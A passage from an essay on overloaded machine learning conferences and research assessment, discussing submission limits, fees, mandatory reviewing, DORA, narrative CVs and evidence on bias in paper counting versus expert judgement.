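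Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*. They measure each author's loss as the share of their papers that the conference rejects, and look for the set of rejections that keeps losses low. Standard software can quickly minimise the average loss, but minimising the loss of the worst-off author is much harder to compute. In the example, the conference would do better to reject papers by people with several other submissions than to reject the student's paper.

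However, no method of choosing which papers to reject can always protect students. If each of the professor's 28 papers had a different student as first author, and it was that student's only submission, three students would be left with none whichever papers the conference rejected. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A simpler remedy is to count each author's papers when abstracts are registered. The professor would then have until the full-paper deadline to decide which three papers to withdraw, and would have to explain the choice to the students.

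For 2027, ICLR allowed each author only one paper without a qualified reviewer on the team, but submissions still roughly tripled. Newcomers can avoid the limit by adding a qualified colleague as a co-author, which rewards senior people for putting their names on work they contributed little to.

ICLR also relies on reputation. It has always revealed authors' names after review, even on rejected papers, and its organisers now defend this as a way to make people stand behind what they submit. This probably deters some submissions, since Rao and colleagues found that some researchers avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. But it deters cautious researchers with decent papers as well as those with junk, and people who don't care about their reputation can ignore it.

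### Charging for submissions

In 2026 IJCAI-ECAI, a general AI conference, introduced a fee of $100 per paper, waived if no author appeared on another submission, and promised to spend the proceeds on supporting reviewers. The professor with 28 papers would owe $2,800. The student with a single paper would still owe $100, because the professor is an author on others, but that is a much milder penalty than losing the paper.

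At an acceptance rate of one in four, the IJCAI-ECAI fee adds $400 to the cost of each accepted paper. Few well-funded groups would drop a borderline paper to save that, and some students already pay companies like Algoverse far more for help getting a paper. A fee large enough to change the behaviour of rich groups would shut out poor ones, unless the waivers were generous. The better argument for a small fee may be that it raises money for careful reviews, which can help a conference recover in Liu and colleagues' tipping-point model. There seems to be no published estimate of how many papers the fee deterred.

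### Reviewing as a condition of submitting

Other rules require authors to help with peer review. At ICLR 2025, anyone with three or more papers had to review, according to CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall*. ICML went further in 2026. Authors had to nominate a qualified author as a reviewer for every paper, and anyone with four or more papers had to serve in some role, with some exemptions.

In principle this solves the problem of volume. If each paper needs four reviews and one of its authors writes four, conferences can grow without overloading anyone. But it does not ensure good reviews, since people who review only because it is compulsory have a reason to rush. Conferences have therefore added penalties. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject all of a negligent reviewer's papers, regardless of merit. ICLR announced for 2026 that it would also reject papers by people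 who posted very poor reviews, such as ones containing false claims or invented references.

Organisers do carry out these threats. CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had been grossly irresponsible reviewers. ICML rejected 497 in 2026 over breaches of its rules on using AI in reviews. If each of those 497 papers had four authors and only one had broken the rules, about 1,500 of the 2,000 authors listed had done nothing wrong. A rejection matters less to a professor with a dozen other papers than to a student who may have no other paper that year. Neither conference has shown that the penalties improved its reviews.

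The journal TMLR introduced annual quotas for authors in June 2026. One of its editors-in-chief, Nihar Shah, also invited researchers to discuss ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. Because an editor already distrusted these papers, they don't show how common the problem is. But a 20-minute conversation takes much less time than the nine hours that three reviews would need, and it doesn't penalise prolific researchers who understand all their papers. It might be unfair to nervous students or people working in a second language, so an editor would need to treat a poor performance as a reason to look more closely.

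### Declarations, narrative CVs and shorter lists

All these rules leave the reward for publishing intact. Reformers who want to change it usually start with the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted at a cell biology meeting in December 2012. It recommends that funders and universities not judge a person or an article by the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal's articles. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. Machine learning conferences have no official impact factor, but a committee that counts NeurIPS papers is doing what DORA opposes, using a venue's reputation in place of a judgement about the work.

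The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, is more accepting of metrics. Under its ten principles, metrics should support expert judgement without replacing it. The manifesto recommends that evaluators allow for differences between fields, judge individuals on a portfolio of their work, and let researchers check the data about themselves. It also recommends reviewing indicators regularly because they change behaviour.

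Signing a declaration is easier than changing how a promotion committee judges researchers. In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations*, McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019) examined promotion and tenure documents from universities in the United States and Canada. About four years after DORA, 40% of the research-intensive universities in the sample still mentioned impact factors or similar terms, and most of the institutions that mentioned them supported their use. China's 2020 instructions had more force behind them, but their effect is unknown.

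In a narrative CV, applicants write about their contributions in prose instead of listing every paper. In UKRI's version, the Résumé for Research and Innovation, they describe what they have done for knowledge, for the development of colleagues, for the research community and for society. A doctoral student who built a dataset that others use can explain why it matters, which a list of papers wouldn't show. But the format favours people who write well about themselves or have a mentor to show them how, and it takes longer to write and read.

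Some funders limit how many publications applicants can list. In 2010 Germany's main research funder, the DFG, set the limit at five per CV. A professor's two hundredth paper then adds almost nothing to an application. A student with two papers can still list both, and may compare better with rivals who have twelve. The limit matters only if evaluators read the five papers. If they look at the venues instead, applicants need five acceptances at top conferences and have a reason to keep submitting until they get them.

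There seems to be no good estimate of how narrative CVs or short lists affect who gets hired or funded. A funder could find out cheaply by giving two panels the same applications, one with full publication lists and the other with narrative CVs, and comparing the winners. Later citations or follow-up work would help show which panel had chosen better, though citations would favour the same kind of researcher that publication counts already favour.

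### The case for counting

People who defend paper counts distrust the alternative, which is relying on professors' opinions. They don't usually think that a number captures good research. A rejected candidate can check a rival's paper count but not a professor's opinion that the rival is more promising. In 2021, 171 Dutch academics signed an open letter objecting to their universities' move away from measures such as impact factors, partly because they thought it would make assessment more arbitrary.

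The classic evidence for their worry is *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997). It compared the scientific competence scores that the Swedish Medical Research Council had given 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships with each applicant's publications, weighted by impact factor. Women had to be about two and a half times as productive as men to get the same score. Applicants with a link to a committee member also scored higher, even though that member took no part in scoring them. Wennerås and Wold could detect these differences only because they had an independent measure, publications weighted by impact factor, which DORA rejects for judging individuals.

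The sample was small and covered one round of applications. *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) repeated the analysis on later Swedish applications and found that women scored about 10% higher than comparable men. Applicants who knew a reviewer still received a bonus of around 15%. Favouritism therefore looks more durable than bias against women, at least in that council.

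*Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 24,000 grant applications to Canada's national health research funder, which had split its funding into two programmes. After adjustment for age and field, men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's in the programme where reviewers focused on the proposed science, and 4 points higher in the one where they focused on the quality of the researcher. The overall success rate was about 16%. Applicants chose which programme to enter, so the comparison wasn't randomised. It still suggests that committees should read the work and be wary of general impressions of the person, which a narrative CV may encourage.

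Counts can also pass on earlier disadvantages, as with the gap between men's and women's publication records in computing. Open criteria protect candidates but also let them see what to aim for. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) showed in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* that after Italy began using citation measures in national decisions on academic careers, Italian researchers' citations came increasingly from other Italians. The rise was out of line with comparable countries, and they attribute it to self-citation and to groups of researchers citing one another.

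Hiemstra, reacting to the number of ICLR submissions, suggested conferences with only invited speakers, and thought this could improve the representation of women and of researchers from low-income countries. It could if the organisers made that their aim, but it would also give a few people control over a credential that careers depend on, with no reviews or scores to audit. Students can at least submit papers to ICLR without being known to the organisers.

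Reading papers is better than counting them for judging things such as whether a proof is right or which author had the idea. It is unproven whether reading leads to better choices of researchers overall, and the NeurIPS experiments give some reason to be cautious about expert readers' judgments. Reading is also expensive. Britain's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, in which panels assessed about 185,000 pieces of work, cost an estimated £471 million. That is roughly £2,500 per piece, though the total also covered assessing departments' research environment and their influence outside academia.

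Hiring committees face the same problem on a smaller scale. If 200 people apply for a post and each sends five papers that take an hour apiece to read, the committee has 1,000 hours of reading. Reading the papers of eight finalists would take 40 hours. Committees therefore have time to read the work of the people they shortlist, but they need a faster way to draw up the shortlist. A reform that covers only the final stage would leave them using paper counts in the first, when most early-career applicants are rejected.
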